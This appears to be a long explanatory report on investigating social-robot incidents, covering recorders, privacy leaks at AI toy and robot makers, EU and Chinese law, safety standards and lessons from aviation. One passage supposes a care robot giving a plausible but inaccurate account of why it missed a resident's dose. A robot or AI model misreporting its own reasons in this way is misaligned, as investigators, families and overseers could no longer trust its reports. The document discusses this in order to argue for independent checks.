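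People may judge a robot's account of an incident by how well the robot tells it. *Human Psychology and Robot Evidence in the Courtroom* (Beale and Lawrence, 2024) reviews experiments on what makes robots convincing. People saw robots with large eyes and baby faces as honest, and were more likely to follow health advice from a robot with large eyes. They also found a robot in the same room more persuasive than one on a screen. None of these features makes a statement more accurate, and the manufacturer chooses all of them.

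One of the experiments resembles an accident inquiry. Participants rode in a simulated self-driving car and had a crash that another driver had clearly caused. Some of the cars had a name, a gender and a human voice, while others drove identically without them. After the crash, participants trusted the humanlike car more and blamed it less. If jurors reacted the same way, a manufacturer could improve its legal position by giving its robot a human voice.

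Beale and Lawrence admit that it is a significant assumption to apply such laboratory results to a courtroom. Lawyers also coach human witnesses and select persuasive experts, so the problem isn't entirely new. People don't always defer to machines, either. In some studies they followed advice more readily when they thought it came from an algorithm, while in others they lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. People might therefore be more suspicious of a robot that had just failed to call for help than of a charming one in an experiment.

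Courts have well-practised ways of testing human witnesses, but these don't transfer easily to language models. A barrister can ask a nurse the same question in three ways and look for contradictions. With a language model, the wording of each question is part of the input and may change the answer, so a contradiction might reflect the wording more than what happened in the accident. Consistent answers don't prove the account is true either, since the model's input may include its earlier answers.

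Salvini and colleagues add that challenging the robot would take an expert on that model, which is expensive. The best expert may work for the manufacturer, which could be the other side in the case. They also describe a presumption in UK law that a computer producing evidence was working properly, so the family would have to find someone to show that it wasn't.

Another problem arises when a company designs a function for one purpose and a court uses it for another. Salvini and colleagues quote the example of a car that monitors its driver for drowsiness. The maker may set the alarm to go off at the first sign, to reduce its liability, and the alarm then looks like evidence that the driver was half asleep. A care robot's explanations could be misleading in a similar way. Developers may have trained it to sound calm and considerate to residents, so it might explain a missed dose by saying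 "I wanted to respect her wishes" whether or not that was the reason.

Salvini and colleagues conclude that investigators should check a robot's account against other evidence and should always be able to extract the raw data. Investigators can use the account to decide where to look. If the robot reports that the resident refused at 9:02, they can listen to the recording from 9:02. If it reports that it tried to call a nurse, the home's phone system should have a record of the call.

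## What recording costs in privacy, and who controls the record

An investigator can listen to what the resident said at 9:02 only if the care robot was recording in her bedroom. The recorder couldn't know that 9:02 would matter, so it would also have saved her phone call at 8:40 and the nurse helping her to wash. The privacy case against the ethical black box starts here, and it gets stronger as the recorder gets better:

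1. To explain why a robot chose an action, investigators need the data that its controller worked from.
2. In a social robot, most of those data are about people: their speech, faces and routines.
3. Nobody knows beforehand which minute will matter, so the recorder has to save all of them, at least for a while.
4. Many of the people it records never agreed to it. A visiting grandchild didn't, and a resident with dementia may be unable to.
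5. Saved data can leak, and a company can put them to uses that have nothing to do with safety.

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 care robots running day and night, a year of recording would produce 8.76 million hours of data. If each robot had one incident every ten years and investigators needed an hour of data for each incident, they would use 100 of those hours, or one in 87,600, and the rest would be recordings of private life that no investigation needed.

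Flight recorders are a poor guide to privacy for care robots. A cockpit voice recorder captures professionals at work who know it is there, and even so, US law bars the NTSB from publishing the sound. A care robot records people in bed, and a resident who knows this may stop telling it when she is in pain, which would make the robot less able to care for her.

One reply is that the robot needs its microphone and camera anyway, so the recorder adds storage to surveillance that already exists. Another is that if the robot says something harmful, the resident may need the record more than anyone. But a possible future benefit to the resident doesn't mean they have consented to being recorded, and the grandchild doesn't get that benefit.

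### What has already leaked

In January 2026 two security researchers opened the staff console of Bondu, an AI toy for children aged three to nine, by logging in with an ordinary Google account. One of them, Thacker (2026), writes in *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* that they could read every conversation children had had with the toy, along with the children's names, birth dates, relatives and likes. They could also have changed the software on the toys. In a letter to the company, US Senator Maggie Hassan (2026) put the number of exposed transcripts at more than 50,000 and asked how many children were affected.

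A month later, the staff of two other senators tested a Miko 3, a robot for children. Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026) told its maker that anyone could download the robot's replies from thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of conversations going back to December 2025. The data didn't include the children's own words. But the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal reports in *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data* that the replies often contained names and details of the conversation, and that the company took the data down after the senators wrote to it.

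The largest leak concerns Eilik and Eiliko, pocket-sized companion robots made by the Chinese company Energize Lab. Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats* reports that the researcher Sammy Azdoufal found about 8.3 million conversations stored as readable text in Beijing. Clubic's *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé*, which relays an investigation by The Verge, puts the number at 13 million. When Azdoufal asked the robot whether their conversations were confidential, it replied that it would keep his secrets. Every night the company's software turned conversations into household profiles with 24 kinds of information, and almost 32,000 of these profiles related to children.

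The number of households affected is less certain. Azdoufal counted 103,956 household internet addresses for the Eiliko alone, but the company's data show only about 74,500 registered robots of all models. Home internet addresses often change, so the count probably includes some households more than once. The number of robots active in the past year, between 61,500 and 68,000, is probably a better guide, though several people may talk to each robot.

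Azdoufal had earlier gained access to nearly 7,000 DJI Romo vacuum cleaners in 24 countries. Though not social robots, they carry sensors around people's homes. He could have watched live through the cameras, switched on the microphones and drawn floor plans, according to *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026). DJI promised him $30,000 and says it has fixed the fault, according to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes*.

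None of these sources describes an ethical black box. Bondu, for example, kept old conversations so that its language model could refer back to them. The leaks therefore don't measure how often recorders would leak, but they do show companies failing to protect the same kinds of data that a recorder would hold. They also suggest keeping the record only inside the robot. One mistake on a company's server exposed thousands of homes at once, but a thief would have to break into robots one by one to get records stored this way, provided that the server can't fetch them.

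### Safeguards and the evidence they cost

Developers can reduce these risks in several ways, and nearly all of them take something away from investigators:

| Safeguard | What it does for privacy | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Short overwriting buffer | Removes everything older than the buffer | Harm that people notice late, and gradual changes such as growing reliance on the robot |
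| Saving only after a trigger | Removes ordinary life between triggers | Every incident that doesn't set off the trigger |
| Derived data in place of sound and pictures | Removes voices and faces | The means to check whether the software heard and saw correctly |
| Encryption with split access | Stops a thief, or any one keyholder, from reading the record | Time, and the whole record if too many keyholders refuse or lose their keys |
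| Tamper-evident log | Very little, since it only reveals changes | Almost nothing |

The length of the buffer involves the simplest trade-off between evidence and privacy. If the buffer holds *B* hours, the evidence survives only if somebody stops the recorder less than *B* hours after the incident. A 24-hour buffer was enough for Rose because her neighbour found her in time. It would be useless to a resident who followed bad advice about her tablets for a week before she fell ill. A longer buffer could help her, but doubling *B* also doubles the amount of recorded private life that a thief could steal.

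#### Why a collision trigger misses bad advice

Some car recorders save data only when they detect a crash. A robot could do the same by saving the last few minutes whenever its acceleration *a* passes a limit *θ*:

save if |*a*| > *θ*.

This would probably work for the push in Saratov. But when the care robot mishears "not" as "now" and gives the resident bad advice about her tablets, it is standing still, so *a* is close to zero and the recorder saves nothing. By the time a nurse notices that the resident is ill, the buffer may have overwritten the conversation. Rose's fall wouldn't set off the trigger either, because she fell in another part of the flat and never touched the robot.

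Saving every conversation about medicine, whatever the resident seems to have said, would be safer than relying on triggers for particular words, such as any mention of a missed dose. Those triggers would depend on the same speech recogniser that made the mistake. The recogniser produced "I've now had my tablets", so a trigger for "not had my tablets" would fail to save the conversation that investigators need.

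Word triggers also save many harmless conversations. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a trigger catches 90% of the harmful ones but also fires on 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 conversations, it would save about 101, of which on average only 0.9 would be harmful. The robot could still delete the other 99%. A button that lets the resident or a nurse keep the last day's data would save some of the harmful conversations the trigger misses, if they realise in time that something went wrong.

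#### Transcripts and codes

Storing text instead of sound gives people limited protection. Bondu automatically deleted its audio recordings after a set period but kept the transcripts, so the leak exposed what children had said even where no recording was left. Once the audio was deleted, an investigator would have had nothing to check the transcripts against. Text is also easier to search. Clubic reports that anyone who got into Energize Lab's database could search the conversations for individual words, including "suicide".

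Decision codes reveal less than audio or video because they contain no voices or faces, though they would still show when the resident gets up and how often she refuses her medicine. An entry such as "0007:resident refused" takes about 40 bytes with its timestamp, so a robot that makes 2,000 decisions a day would need only about 15 MB for six months. Investigators could use the codes to follow a behaviour tree but not to rerun a learned controller, so recording only codes would hinder them most with the robots that are hardest to explain.

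A sensible compromise would be to keep the raw data inside the robot for about a day and the codes for months. Investigators could still find out what the robot decided months after an incident, but they would have only about a day to check whether it had heard correctly.

#### Splitting the key

Encryption makes the record unreadable without a key, but whoever holds the key can read everything. To avoid this, developers can split the key *k* among several people. Choose a random number *c* and draw the line

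*f*(*x*) = *k* + *cx*.

The resident's family could hold the point *f*(1), the care home *f*(2) and an independent investigator *f*(3). Any two could draw the line through their points and read *k* where it crosses *x* = 0. One point alone doesn't reveal *k*, because a line through it could cross at any value. (Real systems use arithmetic that wraps round, like hours on a clock, but the idea is the same.) The family and the investigator could open the record even if the home refused, and the maker couldn't open it at all.

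The maker would also lose the ability to search all its robots' records for the same mistake, so it might not learn that a fault had occurred 12 times before. It could ask each household for permission, or collect only the decision codes.

Encrypting the record doesn't protect data that the robot sends elsewhere. A language model on a company's server has to receive the resident's words in readable form. The Romo vacuum cleaner raised a similar problem. DroneXL (2026) had praised it for storing its maps on the device, then pointed out that this didn't protect the live camera feed.

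#### Making changes visible

As the weakness of the draft recorder's checksum suggests, investigators also need to know that nobody has edited the log. In a tamper-evident log, each record *r* gets a code *h* that depends on the code before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ),

where *H* is a cryptographic hash function. Changing one old record changes every later code, so if the robot regularly sends its latest code to an outsider, nobody can quietly rewrite the past. If a visitor asks the home to delete her voice, the home can remove the recording and keep its code. The rest of the log still checks out, with a visible gap where she spoke.

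A log can mislead even if nobody has edited it. Azdoufal remotely changed an Eiliko's memory so that the robot insisted the Earth was flat, and the owner would have had no sign that a stranger was responsible. A perfect record of the robot's words would make this look like the maker's fault, so the log would also have to show each change to the robot's memory and instructions, and who made it.

### When only the company has the data

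All of this helps only if investigators can get the record. A case in San Francisco shows what can go wrong even when the recording is good. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about six metres.

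Cruise had video of all this and met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department later said that the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that Cruise staff had meant to play the video without describing what happened, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging.

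Cruise also left the dragging out of its reports to the federal road safety regulator. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. Cruise later agreed to pay the federal regulator a $1.5 million penalty. In November 2024, it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report, for which it agreed to pay a further $500,000.

The officials depended on Cruise to tell them what its record contained, a problem that a better recorder wouldn't have prevented. They should have taken their own copy at the start. They could at least suspend Cruise's permits, but a family dealing with a robot maker has no such power and may not even get a reply. According to Cybernews, The Verge tried ten of Energize Lab's email addresses and contacted its employees on LinkedIn but got no substantive answer.

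Companies' published terms don't solve this, because customers can't check whether a company keeps to them:

- Bondu's website promised to limit access to authorised core staff who needed the data. Thacker writes that the whole team shared customer support, so all of them had access.
- Energize Lab's privacy policy promised to delete sound once it had been processed, but Clubic reports that Azdoufal found short clips still in storage, including one of a crying baby.
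- Miko's policy allows it to keep biometric data for up to three years after a customer last used the product. Blackburn and Blumenthal asked why it needs them for so long.

Bondu also concluded from its access logs that only the researchers had opened its console, and Hassan asked the company to explain how it knew. The conclusion may well be true, but Bondu itself held the evidence of who had used its leak.

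Giving the family sole control would create a different problem, because a parent could delete evidence of a crime. Hassan asked Bondu whether it checks for such evidence when a parent deletes data. A child may have told her toy about violence at home, and the parent who can delete the record may be the violent one. Split access would help here too, if deleting a record required more than one keyholder.

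The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already lets anyone the robot has recorded ask for a copy of their personal data. Someone who needs data for a legal claim can also require a company to keep what it would otherwise delete. This could save the resident's evidence, but only if she asks before the buffer overwrites it.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets the user of a connected product obtain the data it generates. The user is whoever owns or rents the robot, which is probably the care home rather than the resident. The Act also excludes information that a company infers from the data, so a maker might argue that "resident refused" is its own inference and withhold it. The family might then have to ask a court to order disclosure.

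### What EU law requires

Three sets of EU rules affect what a robot's maker must record or delete:

| Law | What to record | How long to keep it | What to report | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, for high-risk systems | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | Serious incidents, within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 if someone died | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
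| Machinery Regulation | Interventions in the machine and new versions of its safety software; for some self-evolving machines, data on safety-related decisions | Five years after a software upload; one year for decision data | A machine that presents a risk, immediately | 20 January 2027 |
| GDPR | No general duty to record what a robot does | No longer than its purpose requires | A leak of personal data, normally within 72 hours | May 2018 |

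The AI Act's dates changed in July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the earlier date applies to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics and education, and the later one to AI built into products that EU safety law regulates. Toys are in the later group, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duty to report incidents depends on the same high-risk classification, so in practice it should start on the same dates. A system already on the market by then is generally exempt from these duties until its maker significantly changes its design.

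A one-day buffer alone isn't enough for a high-risk robot, because the AI Act requires both its provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act leaves the contents of most logs fairly open, so they don't have to include six months of bedroom audio, and the GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. Keeping a long log of decisions and a short buffer of sound would be a reasonable way to satisfy both laws.

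The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will require some makers to record how their machines reach safety-related decisions. This is closer to the ethical black box than anything in the AI Act. But the Regulation requires these data only to show a national authority that the machine complies, so it gives an injured person no right to see them. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists a draft European standard that covers tracing logs and the collection of evidence. Makers have little time to prepare, and van der Zwaan (2026), an executive at Solid Sands, thinks some still underestimate how much they have to change.

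#### The robots these duties miss

Many social robots will fall outside the logging duties, including some of those in this story.

The care robot's disputed decision to withdraw came from a behaviour tree. Under the AI Act's preamble, software that only follows rules written by people doesn't count as AI, so the behaviour tree may fall outside the legal definition. The robot's speech recogniser probably falls within it, but recognising speech doesn't make a system high-risk.

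A talking toy is high-risk as a product only if toy law requires an outside body to assess it and the AI is either a safety component or the regulated product itself. Many toymakers can assess their own products if they follow the recognised standards. The Act separately lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, which covers a toy that infers a child's emotions from her face or voice.

The Machinery Regulation may not apply to home companions, because it excludes household appliances for domestic use that other EU rules on electrical or radio equipment cover. Where it does apply, its duty to record decisions concerns safety functions, so that duty wouldn't cover a language model that only talks.

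Performing humanoids like the one in Urumqi would probably count as machinery in the EU. Their makers would have to log changes to safety software, but not necessarily which button an operator pressed. Published accounts disagree about how far the AI Act's duties still apply to machinery after the 2026 amendments.

Near misses are mostly outside the reporting duties too. The AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights. A robot's lunge at a customer that doesn't hurt him, as in Saratov, wouldn't normally meet that definition. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires makers of consumer products to report accidents that kill someone or seriously affect their health. That covers some robots that the AI Act misses, but the regulation doesn't require the robot to have kept a log.

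### China's identity codes

China has started instead with how to tell one robot from another. In May 2026 a standards committee under its industry ministry launched a system that gives every humanoid robot a 29-character code. *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, breaks the code down into two characters for the country, four for the company, six for the model and 17 for the serial number. More than 100 companies had joined by then, with over 28,000 robots of 200 models.

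The standard has a rule of "no code, no market access" and requires manufacturers to recall robots with common defects. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, a company that replaces a key part must get authorisation, link the code to the robot again and retest it. Unitree, which makes the G1, has connected all its robots to the system. It isn't clear how strictly the authorities enforce the standard, since the same report describes large-scale use as the next step.

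Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the committee, said that without a trustworthy, real-time chain of data it is hard to tell whether an accident came from a user's mistake or a defective product. He is right, but an identity code doesn't provide that chain. In the Urumqi incident, the code could identify the G1 that kicked the boy and help Unitree find others with the same parts, but it couldn't show whether the operator had pressed a button. News Ghana's *China Launches Digital ID System for All Humanoid Robots* reports that the platform also logs maintenance, use, joint wear and battery condition. Neither Xinhua report mentions these logs, and they wouldn't show whether the operator or the robot chose the kick.

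The system also covers only humanoids, so a robotic seal or a talking toy wouldn't get a code. Anyone who recycles a humanoid must first erase all the data stored in it. This protects the people whose homes it worked in, but if one of them later discovers that the robot harmed her, she may be able to identify it but have no way to find out what it did.

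## Whether investigating incidents makes social robots safer

Nobody can investigate an incident until it has happened, which is the best argument for putting prevention first. A good safety measure, such as the barrier that was missing in Xiangyang, protects the first person the robot meets, and it works even against causes of harm nobody has thought of.

The simplest limits are physical. A moving arm has energy

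*E* = ½*mv*²,

so halving its speed leaves it with a quarter of the energy, whether a behaviour tree, a neural network or a trainee is moving it. A safe distance also follows from a few measurements. If a robot's leg reaches *r* metres, the robot walks at *v* metres per second, a child runs towards it at *u* and the operator needs *t* seconds to stop it, the crowd should stand at least

*d* = *r* + (*v* + *u*)*t*

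metres away. For a reach of 0.8 metres, a walking speed of 1 metre per second and a stopping time of 1.5 seconds, this gives 2.3 metres if the child stands still but 5.3 metres if she runs at 2 metres per second. A venue without that much floor needs a solid barrier.

Developers can also limit a robot's functions. The care robot that misheard "not" as "now" would not have given bad advice if its maker had barred it from telling residents whether to take their tablets. But it would have been less useful, because it would have had to pass every such question to a nurse. Most limits make a robot less useful in some way, so makers have to decide which ones are worthwhile. Safety standards exist partly to help them decide.

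### What the safety standards require

The main standard for a machine like the care robot is ISO 13482 (ISO, 2014). Makers who follow it design a hazard out if they can, guard people against what remains, and warn users about the rest. BSI, the British standards body, says in a consumer brochure that makers should assess the risk of the robot making wrong decisions, as well as risks such as battery charging and falling over. The care robot's maker should therefore have asked what would happen if the robot withdrew when it should have called a nurse, but a maker's assessment can only include mistakes that somebody has thought of.

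The standard is less helpful to makers on collisions. ISO acknowledged in 2014 that there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury, so makers had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level without an agreed figure. The standard does not cover medical robots or toys. Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021) identified further gaps in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* and called for a new standard.

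In June 2026 the final text of ISO's revised standard was awaiting formal approval, and the 2014 edition remained in force. The draft that ISO (2024) circulated for comment covers service robots more generally, including commercial ones, and adds cybersecurity and data protection. It has clauses on speed, force, operating space, mental stress and autonomous decisions, but still excludes toys.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee objects that the update has no limits, test methods or means of enforcement suited to the complexities of people and robots working together. The 2024 draft does include an example test for braking distance, so Lee presumably wants tests of something harder, such as whether a robot responds properly when a frail person hesitates.

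Makers can consult the British guide to ethical hazards, BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023), which covers psychological and social hazards over a robot's whole life. BSI intends it for managers and operators as well as designers. It is only guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. Winfield and colleagues call this kind of assessment the opposite face of accident investigation, because designers try to find hazards before an accident instead of leaving investigators to find them afterwards.

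### Robots that fall when someone cuts the power

The usual way to make a machine safe in an emergency is to cut its power. A robot on a stable wheeled base then stays upright, but a two-legged robot may fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button. A study group at IEEE (2025) pointed out that most robot standards assume a fixed or stable machine and so don't fit humanoids.

ISO is drafting a standard for robots that have to keep balancing, ISO 25785-1. According to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish it around May 2028. It will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it will not cover robots whose speed and direction of travel an operator fully controls. The standard would not have covered the robot in Urumqi because it was performing in a public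 park, and perhaps also because it was remotely controlled.

China has a draft plan to write many more standards of its own by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the market regulator has approved six, including one on how humanoids perceive their surroundings.

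In December 2026, the industry ministry asked for comments on a plan to write a mandatory standard for the ethical design of humanoids. Xinhua reports that the standard would require robots to keep reminding people that they are robots, limit "excessive" emotional companionship, and give users a single control to switch off the emotional mode. Robots would need the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact. The standard would also cover tracing responsibility. These limits are sensible for a companion robot, but the ministry has only proposed to write the standard, and someone still has to define "excessive".

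Research may not help much with that decision. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concern physical safety, with less work on ethics, standards and cybersecurity.

### What investigators find that designers miss

Designers can't set a limit for a hazard they don't know about, and the most troublesome hazards often arise when several things combine. Rose's bracelet, her robot and the sensors in her flat could each have worked in a test and still have failed together when one connection dropped.

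Aviation has many real examples of accidents with several causes. Haunschild and Sullivan's *Learning from Complexity* (2002) describes a 1997 accident at Southwest Airlines in which one passenger was seriously injured. Birds entered an engine and stalled it, and the pilot aborted the take-off improperly. A flight attendant then ordered an evacuation without telling the captain, coordinating with the other attendants or locating the suspected fire, which didn't exist. The airline also hadn't given all its crew joint training. Investigators counted six causes, and the accident probably wouldn't have happened if any one of them had been absent.

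Comparing accidents can reveal still more. An airline executive told Haunschild and Sullivan about two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on the engines, which lost their oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline looked into why both the pilot and the crew had been hurrying, and found that its culture put on-time departures first. If it had only sacked them, their replacements would have hurried for the same reason.

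Other companies can benefit from such findings if they act on them. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators discovered that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector five years earlier, but Air France hadn't made them.

So prevention and investigation each need the other. The harder question is how many accidents investigations have actually prevented.

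### How much of aviation's record investigation explains

Flying has become safer. American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 and 3.8 in 1981–86, according to figures that Haunschild and Sullivan reproduce. But over the same decades airlines bought better aircraft and engines, changed how they trained crews and came under new regulations. Investigators were working throughout, so we can't tell from the falling rate how much they contributed.

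bidt's *Responsible Robotics*, a blog post by Marina Jirotka, likewise credits good design and tough certification alongside investigation. Jirotka adds that investigation makes a disaster comprehensible and so helps to preserve trust in flying. That benefit is real, but people could come to trust robots more without the robots becoming any safer.

Haunschild and Sullivan came closer to an answer by comparing US airlines from 1983 to 1997. They found that airlines whose past accidents and incidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents, after controlling for other factors. They argue that varied causes force people to look beyond "blame the pilot". Specialist airlines benefited most, while generalists learned from other companies' experience and from general improvements in technology.

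*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016) used data from 1990 to 2007 and found that airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without a clear warning of serious danger. This difference suggests that airlines learn when something alarms them. Better aircraft alone wouldn't easily explain it, since they should make an airline safer after either kind of near miss.

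Neither study compared investigated accidents with similar uninvestigated ones. Managers frightened by an accident might have improved safety without waiting for a report. Chance could also explain part of the improvement, because an airline tends to do better after an unusually bad run, whatever it does.

Comparing countries might better test whether investigations reduce aviation accidents. The Flight Safety Foundation, which credits investigation with helping to lower accident rates, quotes an airline industry official's complaint about the "lack of timely and thorough accident investigations in too much of the world." Researchers could compare accident rates in these places with rates elsewhere, though they would have to allow for differences in aircraft, airports and money.

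#### When an investigation pays for itself

Matsumura, Park and colleagues, in *Modeling the Contribution of Accident Investigation to Airplane Safety*, took a different approach and calculated when an investigation is worth its cost. In their model, society should be willing to spend up to

*C* = *V* × *F* × *N* × *P*

on investigating an accident and fixing the cause. Here *V* is the value that society puts on preventing a death, *F* the number of people killed, *N* the number of similar aircraft and *P* the chance that the accident would recur during one aircraft's lifetime.

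They applied this to Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in 2000 and killed all 88 people on board. The airline had lubricated a part in the tail too rarely, the part wore out between inspections, and the design had no backup if it failed. There were 1,191 aircraft of the same type. With *V* at $3 million, the limit is about $3 billion if *P* is one in 100 and about $300 million if *P* is one in 1,000. An investigation and a new maintenance schedule would almost certainly cost less than either amount.

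For a runway collision that killed 14 people through an unlikely series of mistakes, Matsumura and colleagues estimated *P* at between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million. The limit then falls to $292,000 at the higher estimate and $2,900 at the lower. They conclude that it is crucial for an investigation to distinguish an error that affects a whole fleet from a freak event. Of the 37 major accidents they classified from 1996 to 2005, 17 involved a fleet-wide error, and 13 combined more than one type of cause.

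The model shows why investigation can be worth a lot, but Matsumura and colleagues estimated *P* themselves after reading the accident reports, so the result depends heavily on their judgement. The investigators in the Alaska case also found something fixable, whereas a fair average would include investigations that cost as much and found nothing.

Airlines seem to learn from accidents, and investigators have found faults that could have killed more people. But nobody has shown how much of the improvement in aviation safety is due to investigations.

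### Why robots make learning harder

The same formula suggests a problem for social robots. China's identity system had roughly 140 humanoids for each model in May 2026. If a fault had a one in 100 chance of causing an accident during each robot's lifetime, fixing it in one model would prevent

140 × 0.01 = 1.4

accidents. For a fleet the size of the MD-83's, the aircraft type that crashed in the Alaska case, the answer would be about 12.

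But different robots may use the same parts and software. If 20 such models had the same faulty speech recogniser, fixing it in all of them would prevent about 28 accidents. The best reason for a shared record format is that each maker might see only one odd incident, and nobody would connect the incidents unless the records named the recogniser and described the fault in the same way.

Such a format would do more for some of the differences between robots and airliners than for others:

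| Difference from airliners | How it weakens learning | What a shared record format could do |
|---|---|---|
| Many different designs | A finding about one robot may not apply to the next | Reveal faults in parts and software that several designs use |
| Low price | A team of experts may cost more than the robot | Make each log cheaper to read, and let investigators study many small incidents together |
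| Frequent updates | The software may have changed before anyone finishes investigating | Identify the exact version, if makers have to record it |
| Use in private homes | No trained witness is there, and the family may not notice or report the harm | Very little, unless the family agrees to send data |
| Small makers | The company may have no safety staff, or may close | Let outsiders read the log, though they still couldn't make the company fix anything |

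A robot maker can also send new software to every home overnight, whereas mechanics had to lubricate every aircraft to correct Alaska's maintenance. But an update can spread a new mistake just as fast, so the format should record when each one arrived.

If airlines with professional safety staff learn little from near misses that don't look dangerous, shop staff who joke about their robot's lunge probably won't learn more. A shared format could help by letting software do part of the search. The software could count every time a robot's arm moved fast within a metre of a person, or every refusal that led to a missed dose, so that learning wouldn't depend on somebody feeling alarmed.

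No such format is in general use. The draft for the ethical black box is the obvious starting point, but it lets each manufacturer define its own decision codes. ISO is working on a standard for humanoid datasets, but it covers data for training and testing AI, not incident records.

### Learning and blame

Investigators also need people to talk to them. The trainee in Xiangyang might know that the controls responded slowly, that his manager had told him to bring the robot nearer the crowd, or that he had been looking at his phone. If his answers could get him fired or help the girl's family sue, he has good reason to say as little as possible.

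Accountability can affect what people learn as well as what they admit. Researchers ran flight simulator experiments with novice pilots and analysed pilots' reports to NASA. They found that pilots who had to answer to their organisation's supervisors were less likely to think about how they could have acted differently. These were the thoughts that helped pilots learn from a close call.

Aviation deals with this by running separate inquiries. Under the international rules, a safety investigation is meant only to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Police and courts can conduct their own inquiries, but they don't automatically get everything that witnesses told the safety investigators. Winfield and colleagues add that airlines have a similar separation internally, with a safety department that keeps its information away from line managers and disciplinary proceedings.

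The separation is deliberately incomplete. EU law protects witness statements but allows their disclosure when the competent authority decides that the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations. In the United States, courts cannot admit the NTSB's report on an accident as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but they can admit its investigators' factual reports. In England, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2014 that a family suing over a fatal air crash could rely on the official accident report.

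Victims have a strong claim to the evidence. It would be hard to justify giving investigators proof of the Xiangyang operator's training while keeping it from the girl's parents. The EU's new disclosure rules reflect the same concern.

Investigations of robot incidents could follow aviation by treating the log and the interviews differently. Testimony is protected because frightened people hold back, but the log already exists by the time anyone is frightened. So investigators and victims could both have the relevant part of the log, subject to the privacy safeguards, while only the investigators would have the trainee's interview. A court could still call him as a witness and question him itself.

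This arrangement is fair only if the log is good enough. If the log shows which button the trainee pressed and when, the family loses little by not hearing his interview. If it has no record of remote commands, his confession may be the only evidence of who chose the kick, and protecting it would leave the family with none. The law would also have to require makers to record the important fields, since they have a reason not to record evidence against themselves.

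Most robot operators would find the separation hard to copy on their own. In a care home, the same manager might investigate the missed dose, discipline the staff and deal with the family's complaint. An outside investigator would help. The Health and Care Act 2022 set up a body to investigate patient safety in England and generally protects what people tell it, though its remit might not cover an ordinary care home.

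### What gets counted

To know whether investigation was working, someone would have to count incidents. The existing figures mostly concern other kinds of robot, and they are old. Winfield and colleagues give these:

| Robots | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Robots at work, US (workplace safety database) | From 1984 | 43 accidents, 29 fatal |
| Robots at work, US (occupational health institute) | 1992–2015 | 61 deaths |
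| Robots and manipulators in industry, Finland | 1989–2006 | 25 severe accidents, 3 fatal |
| Surgical robots, US | 2000–2013 | 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths reported |

The two sets of American workplace figures differ. The institute found more than twice as many deaths in a shorter period, so searching the database for the word "robot" must miss many deaths. It probably misses even more of the minor accidents, since two-thirds of the accidents it finds were fatal.

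The surgical figures are more useful because they include the number of operations, more than 1.75 million. That makes about eight reported deaths per 100,000 operations, although a report doesn't prove that the robot caused the death. Nobody seems to have a comparable rate for social robots, and calculating one would require the number of hours they spend with people.

The Machine Record is a public register of incidents with commercial robots. Its entry *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* describes a worker who entered a machine in 2019 to fix a laser, closed the door and was struck by the arm. The entry is based on a single official document and doesn't give the location or explain why the arm moved. Every case links to its sources, and the register requires two independent outlets for cases based on news reports. This is good practice, but it would exclude an incident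 in which a robot gave a resident bad advice in private.

General databases have similar gaps. The AI Incident Database relies largely on press coverage, so a filmed kick is far more likely to appear in it than a missed dose of medication. US safety officials estimate injuries from consumer products using records from a sample of hospital emergency departments. Those records could include a broken wrist but are unlikely to include a child's dependence on a toy. US regulators have required companies to report certain self-driving car crashes since 2021, but there is no equivalent US requirement for social robots. The EU's reporting duties will cover only some social robots.

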